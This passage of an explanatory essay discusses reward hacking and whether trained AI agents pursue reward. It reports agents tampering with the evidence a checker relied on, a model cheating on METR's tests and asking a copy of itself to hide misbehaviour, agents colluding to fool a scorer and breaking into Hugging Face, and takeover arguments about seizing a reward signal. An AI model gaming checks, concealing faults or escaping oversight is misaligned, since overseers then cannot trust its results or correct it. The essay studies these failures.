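Each agent worked on three tasks and could earn up to 2 points on each. It earned one point if it didn't fake any tool use, and only then could it earn the second, for using tools every time the program called the model. Its score was the average over the three tasks.

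After 150 rounds, the second-best agent averaged 1.67, or 5 points out of 6. It recorded tool use more carefully and removed invented results from the model's text. The best agent scored a perfect 2.0 after two changes to the original code. One change replaced the markers with a differently formatted record, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The model could still invent results, but the checking program could no longer detect them.

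Like H59, this was input tampering. The agent left the checking program intact but altered the evidence that the program relied on. A comment in the new code describes the change as a tidier way to record tool use, and the code alone cannot show whether the model also "meant" to defeat the check. Either way, the system would now favour this agent as a parent over the one that had partly solved the problem.

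The researchers had foreseen the risk, at least in general terms. They had hidden the checking program from the agents, and they report that agents cheated more often when they could see it. They discovered the cheating by reading the code, which was possible because the archive records every change and which agent made it. Detection still depended on someone deciding to inspect the code. A perfect score after two changes was an obvious reason to do so, but a trick that raised the score from 1.5 to 1.6 might have gone unnoticed.

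In the main experiment, which used SWE-bench, the score depended on whether the agent's code solved somebody else's problem, whereas in the second it depended on a log produced by the program the agent was rewriting.

However, an outside test is not enough if it has flaws the system can exploit. A few months earlier, Sakana AI had announced a system that used language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported claims that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the usual versions, but added that some of the claims were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. A Twitter user discovered the problem by examining the kernels, so the designers had evidently not foreseen it.

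### Successors that can change more of themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter the step that decided what to improve. It also relied on self-improvement being a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming is likely to get better at improving itself. Learning to write better poetry would not help an agent in this way.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. Their system puts the part that does the task and the part that proposes improvements in one program, which can rewrite both. Its gains in programming were similar to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also improved at reviewing scientific papers and designing reward functions for robots, where the earlier system did poorly unless people adapted it to the task. Among other changes, the system altered its own method of improvement, for example by adding a memory that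 lasted from one round to the next and a record of how well earlier changes had worked. These changes to the method still helped when the researchers moved the system to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems.

The system still could not change the tests that scored it, and in the main experiments it could not change how parents were selected. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify both. That would bring back Lenat's original difficulty, since a program able to edit its own test could get a perfect score by deleting the questions. Such utility tampering was possible for Eurisko's heuristics until Lenat protected part of the code. The researchers do not claim to have shown that improvement speeds up or continues without limit.

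Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, changes how agents earn credit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes how it guides its search with a measure called clade-level metaproductivity. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), this measure combines the scores of all an agent's descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore rank highly if its descendants do well, which makes sense when the aim is long-term improvement. But the measure is reliable only if the record of descent is accurate. If agents could edit that record, one could do what H59 did and list itself as an ancestor of the best performers.

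### Training a model on its own agreement

People wrote the tests for all these systems. Developers can also train a language model without an outside test, using a reward computed from the model's own answers. This is attractive for questions whose answers nobody knows or has time to check.

One such method rewards agreement. *TTRL* (2025) applies it to test questions without using their answers. For each question, training proceeds as follows:

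1. The model answers the question $n$ times, with some randomness, giving final answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$.
2. The training program finds the most common answer, $\hat{y}$.
3. Each attempt receives the reward

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i = \hat{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

4. The program adjusts the model so that attempts with above-average reward become more likely and the others less likely. The size of the adjustment depends on $r_i - \bar{r}$, where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward for that question.

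Suppose the model answers a question ten times and eight of its answers are 12. The average reward, calculated without using the correct answer, is 0.8, so each attempt that ended in 12 gets a push of +0.2 and each of the others gets −0.8.

The method can still improve accuracy, because if a model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one, its most common answer will usually be right. Suppose a model attempts three practice questions ten times each. On the first, whose correct answer is 12, it answers 12 eight times. On the second, whose correct answer is 35, it answers 35 five times, 36 three times and something else twice. On the third, whose correct answer is 7, it answers 9 six times and 7 four times.

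| What the model does (all figures invented) | Average reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers as it did before training | 0.63 | 57% |
| Always gives its old majority answer to each question (12, 35 and 9) | 1.00 | 67% |
| Answers 1 to every question | 1.00 | 0% |

Training first moves the model from the top row towards the middle one. Accuracy rises on the first two questions and falls to zero on the third, where the majority was wrong. If each round doubles the weight of the majority answer relative to the other, the model becomes more certain of its wrong answer to the third question, and its probability of giving the correct one falls from 40% to 25%, 14% and then 8% over three rounds.

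The bottom row is the degenerate maximum. A model that always answers 1 agrees with itself on every question, including ones it has never seen, so it earns the maximum reward of 1 on every attempt.

The middle row has the same reward in the table, but a real model would be hard to keep there. Solving a long problem takes many steps, and an occasional slip changes the answer. If the model gives the same answer on 95% of attempts when it does the working, it can gain the other 5% by ignoring the question and always giving one answer. Every attempt then earns the average reward, so the push in step 4 is zero and training does not move the model back.

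*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found both effects in practice. Training on agreement at first improved mathematical reasoning about as much as training on the correct answers. With longer training, performance collapsed and the model gave the same final answer to every question. The paper treats this collapse as an inherent limitation of the method, and it is predictable from the formula alone.

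This is another version of the dark room problem, except that the model makes its own answers predictable instead of looking for a predictable place. It is closest to a made-to-order stimulus, although the model arranges its own output rather than the outside world. The count of matching answers is accurate, since the model does agree with itself.

### Training a model on its own confidence

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses the model's confidence in each word as the reward. A language model writes by giving every item in its vocabulary (roughly, every word or part of a word) a probability of coming next. If the vocabulary has $|V|$ items and $p_t(j)$ is the probability of item $j$ at position $t$, the confidence of an answer with $T$ positions is

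$$C = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{j} \log_2\big(|V|\, p_t(j)\big).$$

This measures how far the model's probabilities are from being equal. With a two-word vocabulary, probabilities of 50% and 50% give a confidence of 0, 90% and 10% give 0.74, and 99% and 1% give 2.33. Confidence grows without limit as the smaller probability approaches zero.

A model is often more confident when it is right, so rewarding confidence can help. But $C$ is an average over the whole text, so a model could also raise it by adding something easy. Suppose an answer of 100 words has an average confidence of 1. If the model adds 300 words of routine arithmetic with an average confidence of 3, the average for the whole text rises to 2.5, but the original answer is no better.

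The kind of degenerate maximum here depends on which model computes the reward. If the model under training also supplies the probabilities, each update changes both its answers and the standard used to grade them, which comes close to utility tampering. A frozen copy of the original model would keep the standard fixed, but the model under training could still learn to write text that the copy predicts easily, which would be a made-to-order stimulus.

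*No Free Lunch* (2025) compared several rewards based on a model's own certainty. Early in training, these rewards improved the mathematical reasoning of base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, but performance later fell below its starting level. Instruction-trained models gained little at any stage. Africa and Ting's models, which inflated the grades they gave their own summaries, show a cruder version of the same failure.

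A designer can stop training before the collapse by regularly testing the model on a few questions with known answers. The reward can't be used to detect the collapse, because it keeps rising or stays at its maximum while accuracy falls. This method needs far fewer known answers than training on correct answers would.

Another fix is to record the majority answers before training starts and never update them. In the example above, a model that always answered 1 would then get no reward, since the recorded answers are 12, 35 and 9. It would earn the most reward by reproducing the recorded answers, which are 67% accurate. This prevents the collapse, but it also rewards the model for repeating the original mistake on the third question and gives it no reward for better answers it works out later.

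## Whether trained systems pursue their reward

A model trained to agree with itself can end up answering 1 to every question without working out that this would earn the most reward. The training program did the maximising, through many small adjustments to the model. AIXI and the other theoretical agents, by contrast, are defined to choose whatever they expect to score highest. Arguments about those agents apply to trained systems only if training with reward produces something that aims at reward.

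Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks trained systems usually don't pursue their reward. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne think a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of its own reward signal, with fatal results for people.

### What reward does in training

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Such a cleaning robot would rather receive its reward with the floor still dirty than clean the floor without reward. The definition concerns only the agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

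Turner's argument is about policy-gradient methods. These train a network whose adjustable numbers, $\theta$, determine the probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After the network tries an action and earns a reward $R$, the simplest such method changes $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward, and the last factor is the direction that makes action $a$ more probable. Reward only scales the adjustment. The network does not need to receive the reward as an input, whereas every observation AIXI receives includes its reward.

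Suppose a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. When the reward comes, the robot has been processing images of rubbish and bins, so training strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish ahead, pick it up". Turner describes reward as making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. This corrects his earlier claim that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it, which isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general. On either account, the robot can become very good at earning reward without having any rule about reward.

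Suppose the robot discovers that its reward comes from a button. It can predict that pressing the button would make it press the button more often in future and care less about rubbish. Its past training strengthened decisions about rubbish, so Turner sees no reason for it to want this change. The robot therefore leaves the button alone, for the same reason that Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent keeps its utility function.

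Some learning methods guarantee the policy with the highest reward. Value iteration keeps a table of the value of every situation and repeatedly updates each value using those of the situations that can follow. Turner's example is a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. With invented numbers, suppose the drug is worth 100, the journey takes ten steps, staying at home earns 1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. The journey is worth 100 × 0.9^10, or about 35, and staying at home is worth 10, so value iteration sends the agent across the world. A policy-gradient learner, however, changes only in response to what it has tried. If it has a one-in-a-billion chance of making the trip at each step and trains for a million steps, there is a 99.9% chance that it never goes, in which case training never reinforces going.

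Turner doesn't expect real agents to explore everything, because an agent that tried every action would soon kill itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter had already proved a similar theorem about agents that explore until they are destroyed or incapacitated.

Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that want it, just as evolution selected for passing on genes without producing creatures that aim to do so. Training also selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects all do equally well.

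He does expect intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, as some people do, but not as their main motive. An agent that pressed the button by accident early in training would become more likely to press it again, so he advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can predict the effects. He also concedes that training on very different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might strengthen thoughts about reward, since the tasks have reward in common. He had not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. This gap is important because a language model has already been trained on text about tests, graders and cheating, and may not need to discover them by accident.

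Turner concludes that designers should stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise and ask instead which rewards build good ways of thinking. If he is right, it matters much less that compression progress or curiosity has a degenerate maximum. But a system can reach such a maximum without aiming at it, as the model that always answered 1 did. Turner's argument therefore gives little reason to dismiss the risk from a degenerate maximum that training can reach in small steps, each earning a little more reward.

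### Two hypotheses that fit the same rewards

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make the opposing case in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They favour the designer by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. As Cohen and Hutter explain in an article for The Conversation, every past reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera read. The agent can't tell from this record which of the two its future rewards will match.

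The full argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person could.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and weighs what an experiment would teach it against the cost.
3. It does not start with a very strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers want it to adopt, that reward matches the box.
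4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it. Here, the agent has to gain lasting control of its reward signal.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

The agent can test the hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Suppose the box always shows 0.7, the paper shows 1, and the agent loses one step's reward if the test fails. If the agent maximises only the sum of its next five rewards, the test is worthwhile if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 32%. If it maximises the sum of its next million, a probability of about 1 in 430,000 is enough. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in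 Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen suggests building short-sighted agents for this reason.

In this test, the reward always matches the number on the paper, so the agent rejects the box hypothesis and starts maximising the number the camera sees. It can make that number 1 straight away, but the reward might stop if an asteroid hits the camera or if people switch the agent off. Even if the agent is 99.9999% sure of full reward for ever, it can use more energy to become slightly more certain. Cohen and Hutter expect it to compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth and to win.

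Designers might try to prevent this by covering the camera during training and pressing a button to tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the agent can adopt the hypothesis that reward matches the camera unless someone presses the button. This hypothesis is a little more complicated than the original. He thinks it is worth investigating whether designers could make the hypothesis so complicated that the agent ignores it.

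The third assumption probably fails for a program that only plays chess. The idea that reward comes from winning is far simpler than the idea that the program runs on a computer on Earth whose memory records the result. The program would also struggle to test the second idea, because it can only make chess moves. But an agent that does useful work in the real world needs a detailed model of cameras and computers anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

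Cohen has also designed an agent that breaks the second assumption. It considers many models that fit its experience and judges each plan by the worst result any of them predicts. An unfamiliar plan, such as taking over the camera, looks bad under at least one model. If every plan looks bad, a human mentor acts in the agent's place.

### The assumption in dispute

Turner and Cohen disagree about the first assumption, which is that an advanced agent can work out where its reward comes from and uses this knowledge to get more reward. Turner accepts the first part, since he imagines a robot that understands the button, but he rejects the second. His robot could hold up the piece of paper, learn that reward depends on the camera, and go back to collecting rubbish.

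Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that it would take tremendous evidence to convince him that a system could earn far more reward than any person without trying to. His main example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. The agent can't learn during training what every new game will reward, so it has to treat something it sees, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. If it is capable enough, it may learn to interfere with the score display.

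The example shows that a versatile agent needs a way to find out what counts as success, but the score on the screen is different from the reward used in training. A person playing a new game tries to raise the score without caring about any chemical the brain releases when it goes up. An agent could likewise aim at scores and be indifferent to the reward that adjusts its network. But if it started to interfere with its scores, that would still be a problem even if it did not care about the reward.

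Cohen thinks the disagreement is partly about wording. Turner's supporters would say that a program just wants to win at chess, while Cohen would say that it has an enormous bias towards the hypothesis that reward comes from winning. His description treats a different goal as a fixed belief. But Turner's robot has no false belief about reward that an experiment could correct.

They also disagree about what training can achieve. Cohen accepts that evolution didn't make people aim at having as many descendants as possible, but attributes this to how evolution works. It is slow and acts only on what actually happens, so it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training program with a good model of the world could generate imaginary situations where the usual route to reward stops working, and train the agent on those.

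This is a good answer to Turner's point about exploration, because an agent trained on imagined tampering could learn to tamper without having done it before. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free methods, which train an agent without a model that predicts its surroundings. He thought the main lessons also held for methods that use such a model, but the choice of method would affect what an agent came to value. The disagreement is therefore partly about which methods developers will use.

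### Choosing rewards for better motives

The researcher Steven Byrnes takes a position between the two. Turner quotes him as saying that even experts sometimes speak sloppily, as if agents trained by reinforcement learning plan to maximise their future reward. So Byrnes doesn't assume that an agent's goal is its reward. But in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he is much more worried than Turner about what such agents will be like. He expects AI research to return from language models to agents built around reinforcement learning, and asks which reward functions, if any, would keep them from ruthlessly seeking power.

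He cites human social instinct as evidence that such functions exist. In a companion post, *Reward Function Design*, he treats people as agents whose inborn rewards lead most of them not to be ruthless, and looks for the general principle behind this. He says he has made some progress but doesn't have all the answers.

Turner also draws on human behaviour, but explains it differently. He thinks people usually avoid wireheading because reward has taught them to value other things, such as their dogs, and wireheading would make them stop caring about those things. Byrnes puts more weight on what the reward function contains. If he is right, a designer can't rely on training to produce decent motives from just any reward that tracks the task. Copying human instincts without understanding them would also be risky, since people with ordinary social instincts have often been ruthless towards outsiders.

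### A model that cheated on its tests

Developers train current language models partly on tasks that a program grades. In Turner's example, seeking the goal and seeking reward worked equally well, but a flawed grading program can reward a model for passing a test without doing the task. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 programming tasks, 50 of which have tests that accept a shortcut. A model that always works honestly and solves 60% of the tasks earns 600 rewards. A model that takes every available shortcut and solves 60% of the other tasks earns 50 rewards from the shortcuts and 570 from the rest, a total of 620. Training therefore favours passing tests over doing the work, but it doesn't favour wanting reward over wanting to pass tests, because a model with either aim earns 620.

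Small experiments on reward hacking fit this pattern. Africa and Ting's models inflated their own grades. They had learned a habit of satisfying the grader, and they could have learned it without representing reward.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable system, is a harder case. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the model's time horizon in June. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 programming tasks that would take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

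METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In some cases Sol obtained information about hidden tests or answers. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
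|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models in software and research tasks. A reader who saw only the highest figure would think the model was more than 20 times as capable as METR's usual method indicates.

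Sol's behaviour in METR's tests is better evidence of a habit of satisfying graders than of a desire for reward. An evaluation normally scores the model without adjusting it, so cheating brings no reward in Turner's sense. The model could have learned to pass automatic checks in training and kept doing so when given new ones. A system that wanted reward might also cheat if it mistook the evaluation for training. METR observed that Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation.

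Turner's definition requires a choice between reward and the task, and Sol may not have had one in METR's tests. On several of the longer tasks, METR had no data left after removing the attempts that involved cheating. If Sol couldn't have completed those tasks honestly, its choice was between cheating to pass and failing, and even an agent that would have preferred to do the work might have cheated. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

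Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reported that OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that the model sometimes cheated on tasks. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. These attempts look less like a simple habit of passing tests, though hiding a fault could also satisfy graders if, in training, they marked down only visible faults.

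METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected such open misbehaviour, because its monitoring would probably catch worse tendencies too. It would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says that it didn't change any conclusions as a result.)

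### Agents that studied the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents behaved and reasoned. Two of the investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and they spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

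About 1,200 agents, each in a supposedly isolated environment, communicated through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, says that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then worked together for days to make the automatic scorer accept their invalid solutions, and tried to tamper with logs. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that much of the discussion concerned challenges the agents considered impossible. The investigators concluded that the attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", not by stealing the answers.

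This behaviour resembles Cohen's first two assumptions more closely than anything METR reported about Sol. The agents tried to find out what produced a passing score, formed hypotheses about it and put great effort into testing them. Several days of coordinated research is more than habit, even if the aim behind it came from training. The investigators also reported that the agents showed much worse judgement than human researchers, so this kind of planning does not require the very advanced agent in Cohen's argument.

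But the agents were studying the score of an evaluation, and the published findings are consistent with the agents having learned to pursue getting scorers to accept their work. Turner would call this goal a correlate of reward, something that accompanied reward in training and that the system then came to pursue for its own sake. His argument allows for this, though his own examples, such as putting rubbish away, are much less alarming. At least one agent also declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

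Whether the agents wanted reward or a passing score made no difference to Hugging Face, but it matters more for preventing the next attack. If agents have learned to satisfy graders, developers can fix the training graders so they stop rewarding tricks. An agent that wanted the reward itself might behave well under the better graders and still take control of its reward if it got the chance.

Researchers could test whether a model wants reward or wants to pass tests by telling it, truthfully, that nobody will use its score and that the score won't affect its training. A model that wanted reward would then have no reason to cheat, while one that wanted to pass tests might cheat anyway. The experiment works only if the model believes what it is told, which is hard to establish for a model that reasons about whether people are testing it.

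The training data would provide another clue. If a model had often earned reward by deceiving graders, its later cheating could be explained without assuming that it wants reward. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants developers to let outside experts run the models involved and analyse their training data.
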